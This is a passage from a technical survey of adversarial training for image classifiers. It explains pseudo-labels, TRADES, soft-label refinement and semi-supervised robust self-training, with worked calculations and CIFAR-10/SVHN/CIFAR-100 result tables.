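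Logits contain information that the prediction does not. If the logits in the worked example equal the logarithms of the probabilities, adding 1 to all the perturbed logits raises their squared distance from the clean logits from 1.15 to 4.87 but leaves every probability unchanged. A network can also reduce this distance by shrinking all its logits, without moving its decision boundary away from the data. When Kannan and colleagues paired the logits of randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, robust accuracy on digits rose sharply. They suspected that the network was learning smaller logits, and on handwritten digits a direct penalty on the size of the logits worked even better. Adversarial logit pairing later failed against stronger attacks.

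## Using a pseudo-label as the shared target

TRADES pulls the perturbed prediction towards the whole clean prediction, even when the network is unsure about the clean image. An alternative is to turn the clean prediction into a label first, and only when the network is confident. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial self-training for robustness and generalization*, take the confident prediction for a randomly augmented image as a pseudo-label, then train the network to predict that pseudo-label for an adversarially perturbed version of the same image.

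Li and colleagues wanted to improve robustness without labelling more images. Their abstract reports that the added term significantly improved the robustness of a wide range of adversarial training methods, and that the benefit extended to larger perturbations and unseen attacks. They also claim that the term implicitly suppresses distortion of an image's inner representation.

*Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation* describes a different method with almost the same name. A model labels unlabelled images and then trains adversarially on them to adapt to data that drift away from the original training set.

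### FixMatch as the starting point

Li and colleagues' two steps closely resemble FixMatch, the semi-supervised method of Sohn and colleagues. FixMatch adds a second term to the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled images. For $N$ unlabelled images $u_1,\dots,u_N$, this term is

$$\ell_u=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\max(p_i)\ge\tau\big]\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(A(u_i)),\,\hat y_i\big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction for a weakly augmented copy of the image, $\hat y_i$ is the most probable class in that prediction, and $A(u_i)$ is a strongly augmented copy. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the highest probability reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Weak augmentation shifts the images by up to 12.5% and flips half of them horizontally. Strong augmentation applies randomly chosen changes, such as rotation or lower contrast, and then blanks out a square patch.

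The sum is divided by the total number of unlabelled images, including those whose predictions fall below the confidence threshold. Few predictions are confident early in training, so the term starts small and grows as the network improves. Sohn and colleagues therefore saw no need to increase its weight by hand during training. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, FixMatch had a test error of 5.07%, compared with about 40% for training on the labelled images alone.

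They also varied the threshold on one set of 250 labelled images. The table gives the share of unlabelled images above the threshold at the end of training, the share of wrong pseudo-labels among them, and the test error.

| Threshold | Images kept | Wrong pseudo-labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 6.39% | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100.0% | 5.40% | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.8% | 5.35% | 5.09% |
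| 0.90 | 99.2% | 3.85% | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.1% | 3.47% | 4.84% |
| 0.99 | 92.1% | 2.06% | 5.05% |

Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.95 removes less than 2% of the images by the end of training, but it nearly halves the share of wrong pseudo-labels. The threshold must therefore have most of its effect earlier, when more predictions are uncertain. Above 0.95 the pseudo-labels become even more accurate, yet the test error rises by about 0.2 points on a single split, which is too little to mean much. The best value also depends on the data. Sohn and colleagues used 0.7 for ImageNet.

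FixMatch works only if the pseudo-label comes from a weakly augmented copy of the image and the network trains on a strongly augmented one. When Sohn and colleagues took the pseudo-label from a strongly augmented copy, training diverged early. When they used weak augmentation for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%. When they took the pseudo-label from an unaugmented image, the network overfitted to the labels it had produced. This overfitting may explain why Li and colleagues take their pseudo-label from a randomly augmented image instead of the original.

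### Replacing strong augmentation with an attack

An attack suits this arrangement because it looks for the version of the image that the current network finds hardest. The following loss is a reconstruction, which puts Li and colleagues' two steps into the form of FixMatch:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[\max f(x)\ge\tau\big]\;\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\hat y\big),\qquad \hat y=\arg\max_k f_k(x).$$

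The base loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{base}}$ can be that of plain adversarial training, TRADES or another method. For each image, training then goes as follows:

1. The training program crops and flips the image at random, which gives the clean input $x$, and computes the prediction $f(x)$.
2. If the highest probability is at least $\tau$, the program keeps the most probable class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise it leaves out the penalty for this image.
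3. It runs PGD from $x$ to find the perturbed input $x'$.
4. It adds the base loss and the weighted penalty, and updates the weights with the pseudo-label held constant.

The penalty adds little computation because adversarial training already computes $x'$. It needs at most one extra forward pass, for the clean prediction. The attack can also use the pseudo-label as its own target. Like ordinary PGD, it then doesn't need the noisy start that TRADES needs.

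An attack is a poor replacement for strong augmentation if the goal is clean accuracy from few labels. Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong augmentation with the single-step perturbation from virtual adversarial training, using a threshold of 0.5. With 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the test error was 32.26%, compared with 5.07% for ordinary FixMatch and 36.03% for virtual adversarial training by itself. Most of FixMatch's success on clean images therefore comes from the strong augmentation rather than the pseudo-label. Sohn and colleagues did not measure robust accuracy, so their experiment does not show how much a pseudo-label helps against an attacker.

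The threshold causes a further difficulty because robust networks are less confident than ordinary ones. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, measured the entropy of predictions on CIFAR-10. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, is zero for a fully certain prediction and 2.30 for one that gives ten classes equal probability. The predictions of an ordinary ResNet-18 had low entropy on both clean and perturbed images, whereas those of a robust one had high average entropy on both.

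A ten-class prediction that passes a threshold of 0.95 has an entropy of at most 0.31. In adversarial training, this threshold therefore probably excludes many more images than the 2% it excluded at the end of FixMatch's training. A lower threshold would keep more images but also more incorrect pseudo-labels. Some later semi-supervised methods, such as FlexMatch and FreeMatch, adjust the threshold during training, which might suit a robust network better than a fixed value.

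### Hard and soft targets in numbers

A hard target gives all its probability to one class, whereas a soft target keeps the network's full prediction. Suppose the clean prediction is $p=(0.96,\,0.03,\,0.01)$, the threshold is 0.95 and the perturbed prediction is $q=(0.4,\,0.5,\,0.1)$. The largest clean probability, 0.96, exceeds the threshold, so the pseudo-label is the first class.

With the hard target $(1,0,0)$, the cross-entropy is $-\log 0.4=0.916$. With the soft target $p$ it is

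$$-0.96\log 0.4-0.03\log 0.5-0.01\log 0.1=0.880+0.021+0.023=0.923.$$

In both cases the gradient with respect to the perturbed logits is $q$ minus the target.

| Loss | Value | Gradient on the perturbed logits |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, hard target | 0.916 | $(-0.60,\,0.50,\,0.10)$ |
| Cross-entropy, soft target | 0.923 | $(-0.56,\,0.47,\,0.09)$ |
| KL divergence, soft target | 0.733 | $(-0.56,\,0.47,\,0.09)$ |

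The last two rows have the same gradient because the two losses differ only by the entropy of the target:

$$-\sum_k p_k\log q_k=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}-\sum_k p_k\log p_k=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+H(p).$$

In the example, $0.923=0.733+0.190$, and the entropy $H(p)$ is constant as long as $p$ is fixed. A soft pseudo-label held fixed therefore acts on the perturbed prediction exactly as the TRADES penalty does, but in TRADES the gradient also flows through the clean prediction. A hard pseudo-label has zero entropy, so the cross-entropy and the KL divergence are equal. The gradient can't flow through a hard pseudo-label, since a tiny change in the weights normally leaves the most probable class unchanged.

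Above a high threshold, the choice between a hard and a soft target makes little difference. The two gradients in the example differ by $(-0.04,\,0.03,\,0.01)$, whatever the perturbed prediction is. In general, the absolute differences add up to twice the probability outside the top class, so they total at most 0.1 at a threshold of 0.95. Sohn and colleagues likewise saw no significant difference when they kept the threshold but replaced hard pseudo-labels with sharpened soft ones, which move some but not all of the remaining probability to the top class.

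The choice between a hard and a soft target matters more once the attack has stopped working. If training brings the perturbed prediction to $(0.96,\,0.03,\,0.01)$, the soft target's gradient is zero, but the hard target still gives $(-0.04,\,0.03,\,0.01)$, which pushes the network towards full certainty. The same weights produce the clean prediction, so clean confidence is likely to rise too, causing more images to pass the threshold.

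The difference is much larger for uncertain images. In the earlier TRADES example, where the clean prediction was $(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)$, a hard pseudo-label without a threshold would double the pull towards the first class, changing the gradient from $(-0.3,\,0.3,\,0)$ to $(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1)$. With the threshold, the image drops out of the penalty and contributes no gradient. The main effect of the threshold in adversarial training is therefore to remove the consistency penalty from images where the network is unsure, many of which lie close to the decision boundary and are the easiest to attack.

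### What the pseudo-label adds when the true label is known

Adversarial training normally uses labelled images, so it isn't obvious why they need pseudo-labels. If a confident prediction is correct, the hard pseudo-label is the true label, and the penalty equals $\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'),y)$, which is the plain adversarial training loss multiplied by $\lambda$. Adding this penalty to the plain loss on the same perturbed input only raises the image's weight from 1 to $1+\lambda$.

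When the pseudo-labels are correct, then, the method in effect reweights the training images, giving more weight to those the network already classifies confidently without an attack. This could help by focusing training on images the network is ready to learn to classify under attack, much as FixMatch's loss term grows as the network improves. But a researcher could get the same effect without pseudo-labels by using the network's confidence to set the weight of the ordinary loss.

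TRADES never compares the perturbed prediction with the true label, but adding the penalty introduces that comparison whenever the pseudo-label is correct. An improvement over TRADES could therefore come from the added label loss rather than from consistency between the two predictions. To tell these apart, an experiment would have to include a version of the method that uses the true label instead of the pseudo-label.

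A wrong pseudo-label has the opposite effect. Suppose the true class in the example is the second one, so the confident clean prediction is wrong. The gradient is $(0.4,\,-0.5,\,0.1)$ from plain adversarial training and $(-0.6,\,0.5,\,0.1)$ from the pseudo-label. With equal weights, they add up to $(-0.2,\,0,\,0.2)$. The component for the true class is now zero, and the network in effect trains on the target $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the pseudo-label has more weight than the true label.

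The threshold cannot prevent this, because it removes only the mistakes the network is uncertain about. Confident mistakes may be rare, though, since Wu and colleagues found that their robust network tended to have high entropy on images it misclassified, while the ordinary network was often confident in its errors. The program could also discard every pseudo-label that disagrees with the true label, but then only the reweighting would remain.

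A network sometimes predicts the correct class for an image that the dataset has mislabelled. In *Soften to Defend*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) show mislabelled images from CIFAR-10, such as a dog labelled as a cat. They also replaced 40% of the training labels at random. A network trained on hard labels eventually fitted nearly all of them, including the random ones, and its training accuracy ended more than 50 points above its test accuracy. When they blended the network's own predictions into the labels, training accuracy levelled off at about 60%, the share of labels they had not replaced. Predictions can therefore protect against bad labels, although CIFAR-10 has far fewer of them than this experiment did.

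Both Yu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues see a wider problem with labels in adversarial training. They argue that the perturbation changes the image, so the original label no longer describes it fully, and a network that must fit this label with complete certainty memorises it. They consider this a cause of robust overfitting. If they are right, a hard pseudo-label doesn't help, because it is just as certain as the true label and also comes from the image before the attack. A soft target could help, since it can give some probability to other classes.

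Another possibility is that adversarial training already provides most of the consistency the penalty is meant to add. In a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, Wu (2023) measured how far ten-step PGD moved a network's predictions, and found an average shift of 5.94 for a standard network and 0.11 for a robust one. Wu calls the measure the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but that divergence can never exceed 1, so the values must be on a different scale and only the contrast between them is informative.

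The case for pseudo-labels is simpler when no true label exists. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* compares two ways to train on unlabelled images. Plain consistency only requires the predictions for an image and its perturbed versions to agree, even if they agree on the wrong class. The other method requires them all to match one pseudo-label from a separate, ordinarily trained model, so a shared wrong prediction meets the requirement only if that model makes the same mistake. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) uses FixMatch to train the model that supplies the pseudo-labels, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Low Label Regime via Adaptively Weighted Regularization* (2023) replaces hard pseudo-labels with soft ones.

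### Blending the true label with predictions

With labelled images, the network does not have to choose between the true label and its own prediction. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, had already used a model's predictions to correct its training targets, and the two methods below do the same for adversarial training. Both train on a blend

$$t=(1-r)\,y+r\,\bar p,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot true label, $\bar p$ is a predicted distribution and $r$ is its share of the target. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so

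$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),t\big)=(1-r)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),y\big)+r\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\bar p\big).$$

The first term is the plain adversarial training loss with a lower weight. If $\bar p$ is a fixed clean prediction, the second term is a consistency penalty, so softening the label is the same operation as penalising inconsistency, and $r$ sets the balance between the two terms. Yu and colleagues use this identity to show that some forms of training with a teacher belong to the same family.

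The choice of prediction for the blend makes a large difference. If $\bar p$ were the current perturbed prediction $q$, held fixed, the gradient would be $q-(1-r)y-rq=(1-r)(q-y)$. This is the gradient of plain adversarial training scaled by $1-r$, so the target would add no new information. That has to come from the clean image, an earlier state of the network or another model.

Yu and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Label Refinement, uses the first two of these sources. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions and updates it with a mixture of the clean and perturbed ones:

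$$\bar p\leftarrow a\,\bar p+(1-a)\big[m\,f(x)+(1-m)\,f(x')\big].$$

The constants $a$ and $m$ lie between 0 and 1. Yu and colleagues average over time because, in plain adversarial training, the network grows more confident in its wrong predictions as well as its right ones. They measured this with the expected calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Under ten-step PGD, plain adversarial training had an error of 0.18 at the best checkpoint and 0.43 at the end, compared with 0.11 and 0.10 with refined labels. Under Square Attack, however, the error at the best checkpoint was higher with refined labels (0.20) than without them (0.07).

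The target still has to depend largely on the true label, because a network that learns mainly from its own predictions has too little to correct them. When Yu and colleagues raised $r$ from 0 to 0.2, robust accuracy increased from 43.7% to 54.9% and clean accuracy from 82.4% to 83.5%, but at $r=0.8$ they had dropped to 48.3% and 69.1%.

Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification, the method of Wu and colleagues, takes $\bar p$ from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the trained network's. It computes the teacher's logits on the clean image and divides them by a temperature before the softmax. On CIFAR-10 the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training. A temperature of 2 turns the prediction $(0.96,\,0.03,\,0.01)$ into about $(0.78,\,0.14,\,0.08)$, so even a confident teacher gives a soft target. Both the attack and the weight update use the blended target instead of the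 true label.

The teacher's share $r$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95, far above the level that worked best for Yu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues can probably afford this because they reduce the share for each image on which the teacher is wrong:

$$r_i=\mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(r-(\bar p_{\max}-\bar p_y)\big).$$

Here $\bar p_{\max}$ is the teacher's highest probability and $\bar p_y$ is its probability for the true class. If the teacher is right, the two are equal and $r_i=r$. Suppose instead that the first class is the true one, the teacher predicts $(0.3,\,0.6,\,0.1)$ and $r=0.9$. Without the correction, the target would be $(0.37,\,0.54,\,0.09)$, which favours the wrong class. With the correction, $r_i$ is 0.6 and the target becomes $(0.58,\,0.36,\,0.06)$.

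The true class always has the highest probability in the target. Let $d=\bar p_{\max}-\bar p_y$. The true class leads the teacher's top class by $1-r_i(1+d)$. If $r_i=r-d$, the product $r_i(1+d)$ equals $r-d(1-r)-d^2$, which is at most $r$ and therefore below 1. If clipping sets $r_i$ to zero, the target is the true label.

This correction and FixMatch's threshold treat a confident mistake in opposite ways. For a teacher prediction of $(0.03,\,0.96,\,0.01)$ and $r=0.95$, $r_i$ is 0.02, and the target gives the true class a probability of 0.98. The threshold would accept the same prediction and turn it into a hard label for the wrong class. FixMatch cannot use this correction because it has no true label to compare the prediction with, but adversarial training on labelled images can.

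### How much softer targets help

Both groups tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy during training, and "final" is the last checkpoint.

| Source | Training | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 80.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
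| Yu and colleagues | Plain, uniform smoothing | 82.2% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Plain, refined labels | 82.9% | 51.2% | 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | TRADES | 81.2% | 49.0% | 46.8% |
| Yu and colleagues | TRADES, refined labels | 82.2% | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Plain adversarial training | 82.5% | 48.8% | 43.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | Plain, rectified labels | 82.4% | 50.4% | 47.2% |
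| Wu and colleagues | TRADES | 83.0% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| Wu and colleagues | TRADES, rectified labels | 83.4% | 51.0% | 50.4% |

Refined labels improve on plain adversarial training by 10.0 points at the end of training but only 3.5 at the best checkpoint. For rectified labels, the gains are 4.0 and 1.6 points. Softer targets therefore mainly reduce robust overfitting, and they help less when training is stopped at the best checkpoint.

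Softening the label alone explains only a small part of the improvement. Uniform smoothing, which spreads some of the label's probability equally across all classes regardless of the image, added 0.7 points at the best checkpoint. Yu and colleagues also tested temporal ensembling, an earlier method that uses the network's past predictions, and it reached 50.6%. The blend in their own method added 0.6 points over that, so most of the gain seems to come from using past predictions.

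Weight averaging complicates the result of Wu and colleagues, because their teacher is an averaged network and averaging is known to improve robustness by itself. Plain adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 49.9% when they evaluated the averaged network, which is about two thirds of the improvement that rectified labels gave without evaluating the average (50.4%). Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes in its weights, raised the 49.9% to 50.7%, and adding rectified labels as well raised it to 51.2%. The softer target itself therefore added about half a point on CIFAR-10 once the other techniques were in place. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, it added 1.1 points, perhaps because more of the hundred classes resemble one another.

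TRADES benefits less than plain adversarial training in both sets of results. Rectified labels even lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 51.3% to 50.6%, when combined with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that TRADES already attacks and trains with a soft target, the clean prediction, so a second soft target adds little. By the same reasoning, a pseudo-label penalty should help a method that trains only on hard labels more than one that already ties the perturbed prediction to the clean one.

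Both groups' results show that a blend of label and prediction works better than the true label alone, but neither group compared its soft targets with Li and colleagues' hard pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold. A direct test would keep the network, attack and stopping rule the same and change only the target, with the true label at a matching weight as a control.

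## Unlabelled images and the cost of wrong pseudo-labels

A correct pseudo-label adds information only when the image has no true label. A consistency penalty needs no label, so it can use unlabelled images directly. Adversarial training generalises poorly from small datasets, so it has much to gain from these images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, note that the network of Mądry and colleagues classified nearly all its perturbed training images correctly but misclassified 54% of the perturbed test images. Natural error accounts for 13 of these 54 percentage points and boundary error for 41. The consistency penalty targets boundary error, so unlabelled images can help reduce the larger share.

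### Two schemes from 2019

Unsupervised adversarial training, the method of Uesato and colleagues, adds a loss on unlabelled images to the usual loss on labelled ones. One variant uses online targets and the other fixed targets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{online}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fixed}}=\mathbb{E}_x\max_{x'}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'),\hat y(x)\big).$$

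Here $\bar f(x)$ is the network's current clean prediction with a stop-gradient applied, and $\hat y(x)$ is a pseudo-label from a separate classifier trained in the ordinary way on the labelled images alone. With online targets, the loss is the TRADES penalty without the gradient through the clean prediction. With fixed targets, it is the standard adversarial training loss on pseudo-labels. UAT++ combines both losses.

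In the same year, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, independently proposed robust self-training:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss, treating the pseudo-labels as true labels.

The first classifier doesn't have to be robust, because it labels only clean images. In the third step, a wrong pseudo-label is used directly only in the clean cross-entropy, whereas the fixed-target loss uses it as the target for the perturbed image. This difference may matter little in practice, because when the model misclassifies a clean image, the consistency penalty pushes it to make the same mistake on the perturbed version.

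### The argument from the Gaussian model

Both groups support their method with a simple model in which robust classification provably needs more data than ordinary classification. There are two equally likely classes, $y=-1$ and $y=+1$. An input has $d$ values and equals $y\mu$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each value. Carmon and colleagues set $\|\mu\|_2^2=d$, so the values of $\mu$ have a typical size of 1, and the attacker may change each input value by at most $\epsilon<\tfrac12$. They also set $\sigma^2=\sqrt{dn_0}$, where $n_0$ is the number of labelled examples that suffices for a useful clean accuracy. The learner averages its examples and predicts the sign of a linear score:

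$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i,\qquad \hat y(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta^{\top}x).$$

Suppose $d$ is one million, $n_0=1$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, which makes $\sigma$ about 32, and suppose every value of $\mu$ is $+1$ or $-1$. After one labelled example, each weight in $\hat\theta$ is the correct $\pm1$ plus noise of size 32. Clean accuracy is already about 84%, because most of this noise cancels when the classifier sums a million products. But an attack can change any linear score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, and the noise makes that sum much larger. The average score is about 1 million on the correct side, and the attack can lower it by about 6.3 million. Averaging over $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the learner needs about 40 labelled examples to reduce the attack's effect to 1 million.

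The theorems give a general rule for large $d$. With $n_0$ labelled examples, the expected clean error is at most 1/3. With $4n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labelled examples, the expected robust error is at most 0.001. Far fewer labelled examples would not be enough on their own. Schmidt and colleagues, who introduced the model, had already proved that with fewer than $n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}/(8\log d)$, every learning algorithm has a robust error of almost 50% or more. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples don't need labels. Self-training reaches the same robust error of 0.001 with $n_0$ labelled examples and $288n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled ones. That is 72 times the sufficient number of labelled examples, but the factor does not grow with $d$. Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for a single labelled example.

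The proof also gives a price for wrong pseudo-labels. Let $\tilde y_i$ be the pseudo-label of the $i$-th unlabelled example and $z_i$ its noise. The final weights are

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{final}}=\Big(\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_iy_i\Big)\mu+\frac1{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_iz_i.$$

The product $\tilde y_iy_i$ is 1 for a correct pseudo-label and $-1$ for a wrong one, so if a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the factor in front of $\mu$ is about $1-2e$. Wrong labels weaken the signal, but it still points in the right direction as long as fewer than half are wrong. The learner can compensate with about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples. In the example above, where 16% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, it needs about 86 unlabelled examples instead of 40 labelled ones. If 40% were wrong, it would need about 25 times as many examples as with correct labels.

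Wrong pseudo-labels do more harm with real photographs than in the Gaussian model. In the model, the first classifier's mistakes come almost entirely from random noise, which averages out over many examples. With real photographs, a classifier that mistakes a certain kind of cat for a dog will probably do so every time, so adding more photographs of such cats only repeats the mistake.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

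Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and used 32,000 others without labels. Against a 20-step attack with the usual limit of 8/255, UAT++ reached a robust accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 32.5% for training on the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% for training with all the true labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, UAT++ reached 84.4% with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images, compared with 66.0% for the labelled images alone and 86.2% with all the true labels. UAT++ achieved 94% of the gain from true labels on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract.

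Missing labels lowered robust accuracy even less in the SVHN experiment of Carmon and colleagues. Adding 531,000 unlabelled images to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0% at a perturbation limit of 4/255, compared with 86.4% when all the images had true labels. However, the extra SVHN images are easier than the core set, and a classifier with a clean accuracy of around 95% or more will mislabel few of them.

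For CIFAR-10, both groups took new images from 80 Million Tiny Images, an uncurated collection from web searches. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for "none of the ten" and used it to select 500,000 images. Robust self-training with these images reached 62.5% robust and 89.7% clean accuracy, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the published TRADES model. The first 100,000 images accounted for about half the gain. Uesato and colleagues filtered images by search term, then ranked them by the confidence of a ten-class classifier. Their robust accuracy under a stronger attack rose from 52.6% with 100,000 images to 53.4% with 200,000, then fell to 49.0% with 500,000. They attribute the drop to the larger number of images that belong to none of the ten classes. The eleventh class may have protected Carmon and colleagues from the same problem.

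### Consistency without pseudo-labels

A consistency penalty on unlabelled images is much less useful without pseudo-labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* compares training with and without pseudo-labels on CIFAR-10, using the same wide network and 500,000 images. The table reports robust accuracy against 20-step PGD.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
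|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Consistency penalty only | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Plain adversarial, pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES, pseudo-labels | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adding half a million unlabelled images to TRADES with only a consistency loss raises robust accuracy by just 1.1 points and slightly lowers clean accuracy. Pseudo-labels add another 6.6 points of robust accuracy and 6.5 of clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues found a larger benefit from consistency alone when they had only 4,000 labelled images, with online targets raising robust accuracy by 12.9 points. Fixed pseudo-labels still did better on CIFAR-10 with many unlabelled images, and about equally well on SVHN.

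The 2020 paper also uses linear regression without noise to explain why pseudo-labels protect clean accuracy. Suppose the true function is $y=\theta^{*\top}x$ with $\theta^*=(1,0,0)$, and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$. The learner picks the weights with the smallest Euclidean length that fit the data, which are $(0,0,0)$. Adding a second input, $(1,1,0)$, with its correct target of 1 forces the first two weights to sum to 1, so the shortest solution becomes $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$. If inputs have variance 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to $0.25+9\times0.25=2.5$. Fitting a correctly labelled example can therefore make predictions worse on other inputs.

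Unlabelled inputs show which axes the data vary along. Robust self-training uses them to keep the new predictions close to those of the ordinary model while still fitting the added examples. Here it minimises $\theta_1^2+9\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, which gives $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ and an error of only 0.1. The general theorem states that, if unlabelled data are unlimited and perturbations leave the true output unchanged, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error. Results for neural networks only partly match the theorem. In the table, pseudo-labels raise the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8%, but ordinary training still has 95.2%.

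### How many wrong labels are too many

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of label errors by replacing a growing share of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed with up to 20% wrong labels, and at 50% it had dropped by less than ten points. They also tested realistic mistakes, using labels from classifiers with error rates of 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy was roughly flat up to 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. With ordinary training on the same labels, clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every additional point of label error.

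They conclude that unlabelled images mainly teach the network to keep its predictions stable, which it can learn even from an image with the wrong label. This explains the slow decline, but stability can't be the whole benefit, because the 500,000 images helped so little without pseudo-labels.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019) came to nearly the opposite view in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* They trained small networks on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 46,000 unlabelled ones, varying the number of unlabelled images and the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. More accurate pseudo-labels improved clean and robust accuracy, and inaccurate ones did more harm as the number of unlabelled images grew. In robust self-training, the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels never learns from the unlabelled images, and in their tests it labelled only about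 73% of them correctly.

Their remedy, robust co-training, trains two networks to agree on the unlabelled images. Because such networks gradually become identical and can no longer correct each other's errors, each also trains on perturbed inputs that the other misclassifies. The method raised pseudo-label accuracy to between 80% and 90%, and training a third network on those labels improved both clean and robust accuracy. The evidence for robustness comes only from PGD attacks with at most 20 steps.

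### SNORD

The harm from wrong pseudo-labels is clearer on CIFAR-100, where labelling is harder. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) reports that raising the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 30% to about 50% reduced clean accuracy by around 30% and robust accuracy by around 20%. These are probably relative reductions, because the paper's robust accuracies on CIFAR-100 never exceed 29%, and a loss of 20 points would leave at most 9%. On CIFAR-10, the loss of less than ten points was also at most about a fifth of the starting value, but it followed a larger increase in wrong labels, from almost none to 50%.

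The paper's own method, SNORD, changes robust self-training in three ways. First, it trains the labelling network with a semi-supervised method such as FixMatch, so that the network learns from the unlabelled images too. Second, the target is a blend like that of Yu and colleagues, with weight $r$ on the labelling network's prediction $p$ and weight $1-r$ on a one-hot label. This one-hot label is the true label for a labelled image and a class drawn at random from $p$ for an unlabelled one. Third, the labelling network keeps training alongside the robust network and supplies new predictions, each for a freshly augmented copy of the image. The robust network trains on these targets with the TRADES loss.

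Drawing the class at random keeps a doubtful guess from becoming a permanent label. If $p=(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.1)$ and the second class is correct, choosing the most probable class always gives a wrong label, whereas random draws give the correct one 30% of the time. The drawn labels average to $p$, so on average the blend trains the network towards the soft prediction, whatever the value of $r$. This may be why SNORD worked about equally well for all values of $r$ from 0.25 to 0.5, and better with random draws than with the most probable class.

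The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. UAT++ here is a reimplementation that stands for basic robust self-training.

| Share of labelled images | UAT++, clean | UAT++, robust | SNORD, clean | SNORD, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 24.9% | 11.3% | 71.7% | 47.1% |
| 0.2% | 31.8% | 17.9% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 27.2% | 80.6% | 49.5% |
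| 5% | 70.4% | 42.7% | 82.0% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 76.3% | 46.1% | 82.7% | 49.1% |

SNORD is as robust with nine labelled images per class (0.2% of the labels) as with 10% of the labels, and further labels improve only its clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, its robust accuracy rises from 19.0% with 1% of the labels to 22.5% with 2% and 23.9% with 10%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, SNORD reached 16.7% robust accuracy with a fifth of the labels, close to the 17.4% that TRADES reached with all of them.

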